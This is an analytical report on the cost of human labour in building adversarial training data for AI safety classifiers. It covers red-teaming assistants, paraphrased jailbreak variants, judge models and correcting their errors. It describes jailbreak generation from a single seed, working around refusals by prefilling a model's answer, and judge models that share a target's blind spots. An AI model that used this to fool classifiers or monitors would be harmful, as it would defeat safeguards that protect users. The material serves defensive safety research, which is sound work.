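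The students decided what counted as a success, and in the assisted version they did so after seeing a model's assessment. The model flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, and the students chose the same category of failure in 264 of those cases. They also submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. Some of the extra successes may therefore be ordinary replies that students counted as failures because of the model's assessment. Attacks that students wrote themselves during the assisted session succeeded 12.9 percent of the time, three times the unaided rate. The students may have learned from the suggestions, as several of them said, or they may have judged the replies more harshly. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the results without knowing which version produced each conversation. Still, if all 11 unaided successes were genuine, such experts would have to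 reject nearly four-fifths of the assisted ones to eliminate the gain.

Suggestions helped most when people had no ideas of their own. Among the students, 24 said the assistant led them to attacks they might not have thought of, while ten said their own attacks were more creative or effective. Six described getting stuck in the style of its suggestions.

Experienced red-teamers seem to do better when they edit the prompts a model suggests. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners wrote personas, short descriptions of imagined users, and a model rewrote starting prompts to suit them. Participants who made more edits to the rewritten prompts had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One person made nine edits and succeeded four times, while the person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never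 succeeded. This is weak evidence, because there were only 11 participants and anyone who makes more edits also gets more chances to succeed. All the participants had also practised by hand before using the persona tool, so the study can't show how much time the tool saved.

Whether people copy a suggestion seems to depend on the task. In *CoCoLoFa* (2024), crowdworkers wrote comments with deliberate logical errors in response to news articles, and could ask a language model for help. They asked about 1.4 times per comment but followed its suggestion completely in only 3 percent of comments. By contrast, the students who left their drafted reports unchanged were doing paperwork at the end of a timed session, and it is easy to approve a report that is already written.

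Counting prompts can greatly overstate an assistant's productivity. In *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024), 18 professional red-teamers used a tool called Amplio to expand a collection of harmful requests. Working about 24 minutes each, they generated a total of 1,218 new prompts, or one per person every 21 seconds, and most said they wished they'd had the tool before. But nobody tried the prompts on a target model, so the study gives no success rate and therefore no cost per confirmed example. Six participants also found that the assisting model refused some of their requests because of its safety training.

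*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that takes over still more of the operator's work. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent selects, runs and scores the attacks. In about three hours, the system ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model, with a success rate of about 85 percent. If that rate applies to the 674 attacks, about 570 succeeded, or one every 19 seconds. However, the study has no comparison group, and software decided which attacks had succeeded. At half a minute each, a person would need nearly five hours to read the successful attacks, longer than the system took to run all 674.

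People working by hand can still be quicker on some problems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 attack challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent, but on some challenges that required creative reasoning, successful manual attackers were often about five times faster. Only 5.2 percent of users automated anything. Those users were probably more skilled to begin with, so the difference in success rates can't all be due to automation.

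It's also getting harder to know whether a writer is working unaided. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, and 44 percent had seen signs of language-model use in text they had collected from crowdworkers. Redwood's contractors and Bartolo's crowdworkers did their unaided writing before ChatGPT existed. If a developer repeats those comparisons now with remote workers, the supposedly unaided workers may be using a language model of their own. The developer's tool would then appear to save less time than it does, and the developer would be paying for "human" examples without knowing how many of them a person wrote.

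## Making many variants from one human example

Even with a good tool, a person has to produce each example. Paraphrasing removes most of that work. A writer finds one input, the seed, that fools the target model, and a language model rewords it many times to produce variants. In 2021, less than two months into the injury project, Redwood Research mentioned that it had begun using GPT-3 to reword passages that the classifier got wrong. The team hoped that one example of a bad behaviour would be enough to train the behaviour away.

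### How Redwood made its variants

The team gave GPT-3 the seed, four worked examples and an instruction to change names and details, keep the main events and the number of sentences, and preserve any hint of injury in the last sentence. The classifier then scored each variant. The team discarded the variants it blocked and kept sampling until each seed had 5 to 10 that passed. Labellers read those and decided which described an injury.

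The filtering classifier had already trained on the seeds, so it could probably recognise close copies. A variant was therefore most likely to pass if it differed a lot from its seed or contained no injury.

Ziegler and colleagues got 12,514 variants from 1,492 human snippets, a little over eight per snippet. Labellers found an injury in 46 percent of the human snippets and 21 percent of the variants. That makes about 690 confirmed human snippets and 2,630 confirmed variants, or 3.8 confirmed variants for each confirmed human snippet. In the smaller validation set, the ratio was about 3.4.

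### What a confirmed variant costs

Let g be the cost of generating one variant that passes the classifier, and q the share of those variants that labellers confirm. As before, each variant gets k labels at c dollars apiece. A confirmed variant then costs

C = (g + k·c) / q

The generation cost g has to cover the discarded variants too. If the classifier lets through one variant in ten, g is ten times the price of a single paraphrase. Four sentences of text cost very little to generate, though, so g can be set to zero for a rough estimate. With one label per variant at Redwood's 33 cents,

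C = $0.33 / 0.21 ≈ $1.60

A confirmed example cost about $13 when written unaided and about $8.50 when written with the rewriting tool. The saving comes from replacing writing with reading. A labeller has to read nearly five variants to confirm one, which takes about two and a half minutes at the 32 seconds per snippet implied by Redwood's prices, compared with 20 minutes for an unaided writer.

One confirmed seed and its 3.8 confirmed variants together cost about $19, or about $4 per example.

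More variants per seed would lower the average further, but only to a point. If each confirmed seed has n confirmed variants, the average cost is

A = ($13 + n·$1.57) / (1 + n)

The cost per example is $2.60 with ten variants per seed and $1.70 with a hundred. It never falls below $1.57, because somebody has to check every variant. With a hundred variants per seed, halving the writers' time would save 6 cents an example, while halving the price of a label would save 78 cents.

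The low value of q also makes double labelling expensive. A second label on every submission would add 72 cents to the cost of a confirmed seed but $1.57 to the cost of a confirmed variant, because about four-fifths of the labels go to variants that turn out to be harmless.

### Why labellers rejected most of the variants

Many variants came from seeds that contained no injury. Labellers had rejected 54 percent of the human snippets, and the counts suggest that GPT-3 reworded those too. If it had used only the 690 confirmed seeds, it would have made about 18 variants of each, well above the team's limit of ten. A faithful paraphrase of a harmless passage is also harmless, so about 6,800 labels, costing about $2,200, probably went to variants with little chance of being confirmed.

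Labellers confirmed about 46 percent of the variants of confirmed seeds, assuming that harmless seeds never produced an injury and that all seeds had about the same number of variants. On those assumptions, Redwood could have cut the cost of a confirmed variant to about 72 cents by labelling the seeds first and paraphrasing only the confirmed ones. It would have lost some useful training data, since harmless passages that nearly describe an injury can help a classifier learn to tell the two apart. But a developer who is short of failures would do better to check the seeds first.

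The filter causes the rest of the problem. Paraphrasing can remove the injury from an example, and a variant without one is much more likely to get past a classifier that detects injuries. The better the classifier, the more strongly the filter selects for variants that labellers will reject.

Suppose a language model makes 1,000 variants of confirmed seeds, and 80 percent keep the harmful meaning. The classifier passes 95 percent of the 200 harmless variants, which sends 190 useless variants to the labellers. If it misses 10 percent of the 800 harmful variants, another 80 get through. Labellers then read 270 variants and confirm 80, so q is about 30 percent. If the classifier misses only 2 percent of the harmful variants, 16 get through along with the same 190 harmless ones, and q is about 8 percent.

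In general, if r is the share of variants that keep the harmful meaning, m the share of harmful variants that the classifier misses, and p the share of harmless variants that it passes, then

q = r·m / (r·m + (1 − r)·p)

The table applies this to the invented batch of 1,000 variants, with labels at 33 cents.

| Harmful variants the classifier misses | Harmful variants that pass | Harmless variants that pass | Share confirmed (q) | Labelling cost per confirmed variant |
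| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 160 | 190 | 46% | $0.72 |
| 10% | 80 | 190 | 30% | $1.11 |
| 2% | 16 | 190 | 8% | $4.25 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 190 | 2% | $16.00 |

The top row happens to match the 46 percent estimated for Redwood's confirmed seeds. In the bottom row, a confirmed variant costs more than the $13 that an unaided writer's example cost against Redwood's original classifier. Writers also get slower as the target improves, so it may be fairer to compare with the $28 that Redwood would have paid per example after adversarial training. Even then, a writer's example costs less than twice as much as a confirmed paraphrase, down from eight times as much.

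A generator that preserved meaning more often would make labelling much cheaper. If 95 percent of variants kept their meaning instead of 80 percent, a classifier that missed 2 percent of harmful variants would pass 19 harmful and about 48 harmless variants out of every 1,000 generated. That would raise q from 8 to 29 percent and cut the labelling cost from $4.25 to $1.16. Redwood used GPT-3, and a current model would probably leave out the injury less often.

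Labelling mistakes also do more damage when q is low. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 3 percent of the harmless variants as harmful. If 30 percent of all variants are truly harmful, about 7 percent of those marked harmful are actually harmless. If only 8 percent are truly harmful, that figure rises to about 26 percent. The developer then needs second labels, which are also most expensive when q is low.

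### A thousand variants of one attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of Redwood's 2021 hope of learning from a single example. They worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give harmful help its developer trained it to refuse. They argued that no defence had yet stopped all such attacks, so developers should also learn to block a new type of attack soon after seeing it.

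The experiments used three chatbots, each guarded by a classifier that checked incoming prompts, and six automated types of attack. For each type, the developer saw one successful example. From that example, the language model Llama-3.1-70B made 1,000 attempts to write a new attack in the same style but with a different harmful goal. Redwood's paraphrases, by contrast, had kept the harmful event and changed the details around it.

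Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants. The most effective was to retrain the guarding classifier on them and an equal number of harmless prompts, then reset its threshold so that the system refused about as often as before. With one observed example per attack type, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which the classifier hadn't seen, more than 15-fold. Writing text-matching rules from the same variants also worked well against attacks of the same types, but much less well against altered ones.

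Making more variants lowered the average success rate across the original and altered attacks from 12 percent with no variants to about 1.3 percent with 1,000 attempts per type. Without variants, the researchers repeated the one observed attack until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from the differences between variants rather than the amount of training. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest, which had about fifty times as many parameters, cut the success rate by only about 40 percent, and some stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

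A generator's safety training can matter more than its size, because a model that refuses to write attacks is no use here. *AutoRed* (2025), a paper on a system for generating adversarial prompts, compared three generators on a dataset of 50,000 entries. A judge model kept 4,512 prompts from the small Mistral-7B and 1,944 from the larger Mistral-Large. It kept none from Llama3-8B, probably because of its stronger safety training. Peng and colleagues also suggest that refusals may help explain their uneven results, although they avoided some refusals by writing the start of the model's answer.

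Rapid Response cost almost nothing in human labour because nobody checked the variants. The classifier trained on 5,000 to 6,000 examples, essentially every attempt at five or six types of attack. Checking 6,000 examples at Redwood's 33 cents each would have cost about $2,000, and probably more, since some of these attacks span several messages and take longer to read than Redwood's four sentences of fiction. By comparison, six successful attacks written by experts would cost about $310, at the 2026 cost of $52 each.

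The variants were not checked, and Peng and colleagues say that the generator often failed to write a faithful one. They print examples in which the harmful goal has become innocent, and the classifier learned to treat these as attacks too. To measure the harm this did, they tested the retrained classifier on a collection of real user prompts, and it refused only slightly more of them than before. However, its training data had included harmless prompts from the same collection, so that result may be too favourable.

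The evidence has other gaps. Programs produced all the attacks, so nobody was adapting to the new defence. The researchers thought of the altered versions themselves, and a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The 240-fold reduction shows that variants can teach a classifier to recognise more attacks from the same program, but a determined person might get around it much sooner.

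*Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that developers nonetheless use the method in production, including in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter level of protection for the company's more capable models. The method suits attacks that change slowly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a classifier on one month of chatbot traffic and found that it gradually became less effective as new attacks appeared. Because this change was gradual, variants of recent attacks have a fair chance of resembling the next ones. If an attack is radically new, developers have to notice it and add a new seed before they can generate variants of it.

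Other developers generate far more text than people could check. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a training set of one million queries, half safe and half unsafe, including 200,000 paraphrases. Checking the paraphrases alone at Redwood's price would cost $66,000, so work on this scale has to rely on the generator to paraphrase accurately or on a judge model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, also augmented its training data extensively to make it more varied, but the original examples came from written rules rather than observed attacks.

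### Learning from a whole collection of human attacks

A generator can also learn from many human examples at once instead of rewording them one by one. Bartolo and colleagues did this for reading comprehension in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), before they built their writing assistant. They trained a model on questions that people had written to fool earlier systems. The model then wrote its own questions, and other models filtered out or relabelled those whose answers looked wrong. This produced 314,811 synthetic questions, and no human checked them individually.

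The researchers then used new human attackers to test whether the synthetic questions helped, which Rapid Response did not do. Crowdworkers fooled the model 17.6 percent of the time when it was trained without the synthetic questions and 8.8 percent when it was trained with them. A worker needed about 11 questions for each success, up from about six. If the time per question stayed the same, the synthetic data doubled the time needed for each success, as all three of Redwood's rounds together had done for its classifier.

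The human examples were still essential, because synthetic questions alone trained a worse model than human-written ones. When another 1.5 million synthetic questions were added, crowdworkers fooled the model 12.3 percent of the time, which is better than 17.6 percent but worse than the result with about a sixth as much synthetic data. Some of the gap may be due to chance, and the extra questions may have been poorer. A developer can't assume that a larger batch from the same generator will improve the model.

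The synthetic questions also made later human examples more expensive. The model that crowdworkers attacked in the writing-assistant study was trained partly on these questions, and its unaided fooling rate was only 1.86 percent, down from 8.8 percent. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a stronger underlying model and stricter validation, so the synthetic questions explain only part of it.

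By then they had become more cautious about fully synthetic data. They wrote that it inevitably limits diversity, because no person adds anything new once the generator is trained. They also saw no guarantee that synthetic questions that help against one target model would still help against a stronger one or in a later round. These concerns led them to build the writing assistant.

### How much a variant adds

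A variant is worth less than a fresh example if it repeats what the seed has already taught the model. Researchers estimate the repetition by comparing texts automatically. *AutoRed* converts each text into a single embedding that represents its meaning, and calculates

D = 1 − (1/N) Σ cos(hᵢ, hᵢ′)

where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the embeddings of a seed and its variant, and N is the number of pairs. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so D is zero if every variant means exactly the same as its seed. A higher D isn't always better, though. A variant that has lost the harmful meaning can score well on D, and labellers will reject it. A developer who chooses variants for diversity should therefore check whether q has fallen.

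Self-BLEU, another common measure, compares the wording of each text with the rest of the set. A higher score means more repeated phrases. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) chose its seeds partly for their low score, but the score rose to 0.43 after an automated attacker turned them into adversarial prompts. According to the paper, this rise is expected because the attacker uses a fixed set of strategies and their associated vocabulary. If so, generating more prompts this way would mostly repeat the same phrases.

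The way a developer asks for variants can reduce the repetition. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) made variants of ordinary tasks for AI agents that operate a computer. Over several turns of conversation, a model proposed several candidates with estimated probabilities. When the researchers asked for variants in a single step instead, Self-BLEU, a measure of similarity among the variants, rose by 0.14 on average. The most capable generators benefited most from the multi-turn technique, so a strong model may be worth its price for variety even if it adds little in other ways.

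Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five members of one family reveals less than interviewing five strangers. If ρ is the correlation between examples from the same seed, a seed with n variants is worth

E = (1 + n) / (1 + n·ρ)

independent examples. The formula is exact for estimating an average and only a loose analogy for training a model, and nobody has measured ρ for Redwood's variants. It still gives an idea of how much the $4 average could mislead. With ρ at 0.2, Redwood's seeds and variants would cost about $7 per independent example. With ρ at 0.5 the cost would be $11.50, and above about 0.6 it would have been cheaper to pay for new human examples at $13.

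By the same calculation, the best number of confirmed variants per seed at Redwood's prices is four or five if ρ is 0.2, and about two if it is 0.5. Redwood's 3.8 was therefore reasonable unless its variants were very alike. If checking is free, as in Rapid Response, only the cost of computing limits the best number. Rapid Response also shows that ρ can be well below 1, because a thousand variants protected the chatbots much better than a thousand copies of the same attack.

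Paraphrasing can't supply a tactic that none of the seeds contains. Redwood's contractors kept reusing the same few tactics, and Ziegler told Filan that there were almost certainly others. GPT-3 changed the names and details in their stories but was instructed to keep the events. If 50 seeds depend on the same tactic, their variants give a developer hundreds of examples of that tactic.

Machine-made variants may also share a style that the target model can learn to spot. Redwood Research came to suspect that much of its classifier's improvement came from recognising telltale signs of the team's own attacks, not from a wider gain in robustness. It suspected this of all three rounds, but paraphrases seem especially likely to have this problem because one model wrote them all from the same four worked examples.

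A test set made of variants would hide this weakness, since the classifier would do well on text that resembled its training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a later version of Anthropic's system, warns that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases. The team used automated tests to work quickly between versions, but concluded that it still needed people to attack the system regularly.

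## Checking examples with fewer human labels

Most of the human work on machine-made variants is reading, since Redwood's labellers had to read nearly five variants to confirm one. A judge model, a language model that labels examples in place of a person, can do some of this reading. How much a developer can safely hand over depends on how often the judge is wrong and how reliable the human labels are.

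### How people check examples

Redwood's labellers answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" when asked whether the last sentence of a snippet contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues audited some of the answers. If people disagreed about a training snippet, a staff member's label overrode a contractor's. Otherwise the team used the most common answer, and broke ties by choosing the answer closer to "Yes". They also trained the classifier to treat "Unsure" as an injury, because they preferred a filter that blocked too much to one that blocked too little. In the test sets, a more trusted auditor settled disagreements between the two labellers.

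In their study of writing assistants, Bartolo and colleagues recruited validators from a separate pool of crowdworkers and removed all questions by any worker whose validity rate was below 80 percent. This removes careless work with little labour, but it also discards those workers' valid questions.

Redwood's pairs of labellers disagreed on 0.39 percent of ordinary snippets and 10.2 percent of adversarial ones. The comparison is slightly unfair, because only 2.4 percent of the ordinary snippets contained an injury. Two people who answered "No" every time would never disagree. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

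κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of cases in which two labels match. Pₑ is the share that would match if both people answered at random while giving each answer as often as they actually did. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Redwood's percentages give a kappa of about 0.92 for ordinary snippets and 0.62 for adversarial ones (assuming that 84 percent of those contained an injury, as in the final attacks). So adversarial examples are harder to check even after correcting for chance agreement, though the gap is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

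Bartolo's validators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. This statistic measures agreement among several labellers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentage of questions on which two validators agreed depends on how often they answered "valid". If 90 percent of their answers were "valid", random answers would match 82 percent of the time, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean that two validators agreed on about 90 percent of questions. If only half were "valid", random answers would match 50 percent of the time, and the same kappa would mean 73 percent agreement.

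Labellers often disagree on adversarial examples, partly because writers can easily lower a classifier's injury score by making the injury less explicit, which also makes it harder for labellers to recognise. A misunderstanding between Redwood and its vendor made this worse by leaving the test labels without an "Unsure" option, and many borderline attacks were labelled "Yes". Some of the 84 percent of final attacks that labellers confirmed would therefore fail a stricter check, so each clear-cut example took more labour than the earlier figures suggest.

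Doubtful labels matter even more when failures are very rare. In 100,033 ordinary snippets, Redwood's four classifiers together missed only four distinct injuries. The researchers reread those four snippets and found one clear injury and three that depended on interpretation. With so few misses, changing a couple of debatable labels can double or halve the measured failure rate.

People also have trouble judging chatbots. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes harm ratings that differed by 100 points between differently worded prompts with the same meaning. It also warns that ordinary annotators may not know enough about subjects such as nuclear reactors to tell whether an answer is dangerous. So when a judge model disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong.

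### A two-stage check

In a two-stage check, a judge model checks every example and people label only the ones it passes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants that got past the target model, and 21 percent are valid, as at Redwood. The judge correctly classifies 90 percent of the valid variants and 90 percent of the invalid ones. It passes 189 of the 210 valid variants and 79 of the 790 invalid ones, so people label 268 variants, of which about 70 percent are valid.

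Without the judge, people would have to label 1,000 variants to confirm 210, or 4.8 labels per confirmed variant. Using the judge reduces this to 1.4. At Redwood's 33 cents a label, the labelling cost per confirmed variant falls from $1.57 to 47 cents. The developer loses 21 of the 210 valid variants but can generate more to replace them.

Let v be the share of variants that are valid, s the share of valid variants that the judge passes, and f the share of invalid variants that it passes by mistake. The number of human labels per confirmed variant is then

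L = 1 + (1 − v)·f / (v·s)

L is never below 1, because a person reads every confirmed variant. Getting the judge to pass fewer invalid variants saves more labels than getting it to pass more valid ones. L falls from 1.4 to 1.2 if the judge passes 5 percent of invalid variants instead of 10, but hardly changes if it passes 95 percent of valid variants instead of 90.

The saving grows as the target model improves. Against a strong classifier, when only 2 percent of the variants that pass are valid, the same judge cuts the labels needed per confirmed variant from 50 to about 6.4, and the cost from more than $16 to $2.10. With the judge, paraphrasing stays much cheaper than human writing even when the target is hard to fool.

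Screening by the judge also reduces the effect of labellers' mistakes. Suppose labellers wrongly accept 3 percent of the invalid variants they read. Without screening, about 10 percent of the variants they confirm would be invalid, compared with about 1 percent with screening. This assumes that labellers and the judge make mistakes on different variants, so the benefit would be smaller if both tend to misjudge the same ambiguous sentences.

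A more serious risk is that the judge misses the same texts as the target model. Every variant has already got past the target, so a judge that catches 90 percent of ordinary harmful texts may catch far fewer of these. If it catches only half, it passes 105 valid variants and the same 79 invalid ones. Half the valid variants are then lost, but the labelling cost per confirmed variant rises only from 47 to 58 cents. A developer who tracked only that cost would hardly notice the loss, even though the missing variants may well be the most useful ones for training the target.

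### How often judge models are wrong

The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that take audio as input, would make a good first stage. People labelled 500 responses without seeing its verdicts. The judge had flagged 183 of the 186 they considered unsafe and 43 of the 314 they considered safe. If it screened Redwood's variants equally well, people would need about 1.5 labels per confirmed variant and would lose less than 2 percent of the valid ones. Most of its mistakes were false alarms about harmless discussions of dangerous topics, which people can correct at the second stage.

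A developer needs this kind of item-by-item comparison because totals can be close even when many individual labels are wrong. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 responses unsafe and the language model GPT-4o marked 150. With those totals, the two could have disagreed on as few as 14 responses or as many as 286.

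How well automated labels match human ones depends heavily on the choice of judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses, which came from an automated attack on two small chatbots. One judge searched for refusal phrases, three were safety classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different prompts. One of the researchers labelled all the responses by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. The judges' agreement with these labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

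The table shows what would have happened if people had read only the responses an evaluator flagged, calculated from the published error counts.

| First-stage screen | Responses people would read | Successful attacks found, out of 48 | Human labels per confirmed attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,040 | 48 | 21.7 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 1.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 1.4 |
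| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 4.5 |
| Flagged by any of the eight | 122 | At least 45 | At most 2.7 |

The HarmBench classifier needs the fewest labels per confirmed attack, but it misses 21 of the 48 attacks. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, misses three and needs only slightly more labels per confirmed attack. Combining all eight classifiers nearly doubles the amount people have to read and finds at most three more attacks than Llama Guard 3 alone.

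Some of these errors have simple causes. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. It also processes the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Other errors arose because the evaluator applied a different definition of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. A GPT-4o prompt that stated its criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer agreed best with the human labels. Writing the labellers' rules into the evaluator's prompt is therefore a sensible first step, though the four prompts also differed in other ways, and all the human labels came from one person.

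*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used a large two-stage check, reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, screened the responses with a judge called StrongREJECT, and had people label 6,642 of those it had marked harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-example quiz did the rest. People agreed that only 1,437 (22 percent) were harmful, so each confirmed example took 4.6 labels even after screening.

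A fairly accurate judge can produce a result like that when real successes are rare. If one response in 100 is harmful, and the judge catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest, fewer than a quarter of the flagged responses are harmful. One of the attacks used up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. On one model, this attack appeared to be the most successful of those compared, but it had the lowest success rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

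The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of the labelled responses, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. StrongREJECT had already removed the obviously harmless responses, so the other judges were given only those that a similar model had rated harmful. The result suggests that a second judge would add very little after the first, not that judges are useless as a first stage. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT rejected, so the number of harmful responses it missed is unknown.

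Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to fail on the same responses. One judge was right 59 percent of the time overall, but only 30 percent when the other three were all wrong. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern on exam-style questions. They measured how far models' mistakes overlap, using a formula of the same form as kappa. Nine judge models then marked other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A large Qwen model, for example, marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 percent of the time,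 although the small Qwen scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama scored 51 percent.

Most of the judges in the safety studies date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A better judge may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them with a strong target. The study's questions tested knowledge, not safety, so it's unclear how strongly this applies to adversarial examples. As a precaution, a developer can choose a judge from a different model family than the target, and should test it on examples that have already fooled the target.

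### Choosing what people should label

Developers can also reduce the number of labels they need by choosing carefully which examples people read. Redwood's team worked with ordinary story snippets, which are cheap to generate but expensive to label. Suppose the system blocks every snippet that the classifier gives more than a 1 percent chance of containing an injury. People looking for missed injuries can then skip the blocked snippets. Redwood recommended labelling the snippets that fall just below that threshold.

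The argument depends on the classifier being calibrated, meaning that its scores match real frequencies. If so, 0.9 percent of the snippets it scores as 99.1 percent likely to be safe will be unsafe, as will 0.1 percent of those it scores at 99.9 percent. People would have to read about 111 snippets to find a miss in the first group and 1,000 in the second, which would cost $37 and $330 at Redwood's prices. Even $37 is more than the $28 that an unaided writer's example cost after adversarial training, but it pays for a failure that the story generator really produces.

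Redwood's classifier was badly calibrated at that stage. A score of 10 percent meant a much lower real chance of injury, so finding a miss would have taken more labels than calculated here. The ratio of nine to one may also be wrong. The advice still holds as long as snippets with higher scores are more likely to contain injuries.

A reader objected that people should label the snippets that the classifier scores near 50 percent, because those labels teach it the most. Every snippet either contains an injury or doesn't, so a score of 50 percent means that the classifier has no idea which. The usual measure of how much a yes-or-no label reveals is

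H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of "yes". A label is worth 1 bit of information at 50 percent and only 0.07 bits at 0.9 percent. Choosing the examples that a model is least sure about is a standard technique, known as uncertainty sampling.

Another reader replied that the aim is to make fewer wrong decisions, so information is only useful if it changes one. The system already blocks a harmful snippet with a score of 50 percent, and would still block it if the score rose to 100 percent. Raising another harmful snippet from 0.9 to 1.1 percent moves it past the threshold and prevents a failure. The first reader answered that labels from the middle of the range help the classifier tell harmful text from harmless in general, which could improve its scores near the threshold too.

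For finding failures, Redwood's rule is clearly better, because a snippet that the system blocks can't be a missed injury. The dispute is about training, and there is little evidence to settle it. Ziegler and colleagues tried training methods that gave more weight to mistakes near the threshold, and the resulting classifiers behaved much like the ordinary ones. This is only weak evidence against emphasising the threshold in training, because they changed how the classifier learned from its examples rather than which examples people labelled, and they collected no rigorous data on the result. A developer labelling for both purposes could reasonably divide the labels between the two regions.

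Disagreement between judges is another guide. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, all eight evaluators rejected 918 responses and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successful attacks. At most three successes were among the 918, since Llama Guard 3 missed only three in total. Sending the split cases to people would therefore have used about a tenth of the labels and found most of the attacks. (A judge that spots the target's mistakes could also become part of the filter itself.)

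Judges can also be unanimously wrong, so people should read a random sample of the variants the judges reject. In the earlier example, the judge rejects 732 of every 1,000 variants, and 21 of those are valid. A labeller who reads 300 rejected variants from a large batch should find about nine valid ones. If the judge shares the target's blind spots and accepts only half the valid variants, the labeller should find about 39. The check costs $99 and makes it easy to distinguish the two cases, whereas the labelling cost per confirmed variant doesn't.

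### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how many examples are valid, not which ones. The judge can then label the whole batch, and people can label a small random sample to correct the judge's count.

The raw total can be badly wrong. If α is the true share of successful attacks, the judge will on average report

A = s·α + f·(1 − α)

where s and f are the shares of real successes and of failures that it marks as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two systems that both fail under half of all attacks. The judge labels 80 percent of the responses correctly for each system, but it reports a success rate of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other. It produces this gap if it catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of failures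 on the first system, against 76 and 16 percent on the second. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target and attack method.

Wan and colleagues' results show the same problem in practice. Human labelers judged the attack successful on 4.2 percent of one chatbot's responses and 5.0 percent of the other's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4 and 1.9 percent, and OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent, so which chatbot looked safer depended on the evaluator. A developer comparing a model before and after retraining could likewise mistake a change in the judge's errors for a change in the model.

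*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method of correcting the judge's results. People label a random sample, and the developer compares the judge's labels with theirs on the same items. The developer then subtracts the average difference from the judge's result for the whole batch.

Suppose a judge marks 26.8 percent of 10,000 variants as valid. People label 500 of the variants and find 105 valid, or 21 percent. On those 500, the judge rejected 10 valid variants and passed 40 invalid ones, so it marked 135 as valid, or 27 percent. That is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole batch is 26.8 − 6 = 20.8 percent.

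The people's own estimate, 21 percent, is almost the same. The benefit of the correction is a smaller margin of error. For a 95 percent confidence interval, the margin is

± 1.96·√(σ²_d/n + σ²_j/N)

where σ²_d is the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the person's, σ²_j is the variance of the judge's labels, n is the number of human labels and N the number of machine labels. In the example the margin is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the 500 human labels alone. People would have to label about 780 variants to do as well without the judge, so the correction saves about 280 labels, or $92.

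That saving is modest, but it grows quickly as the judge gets more accurate. With a judge that is right 97 percent of the time, the same 500 human labels would give an estimate as precise as one from more than 2,100 human labels alone. With a judge that is right only 80 percent of the time, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the 500 human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge less weight when its labels are poor. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs.

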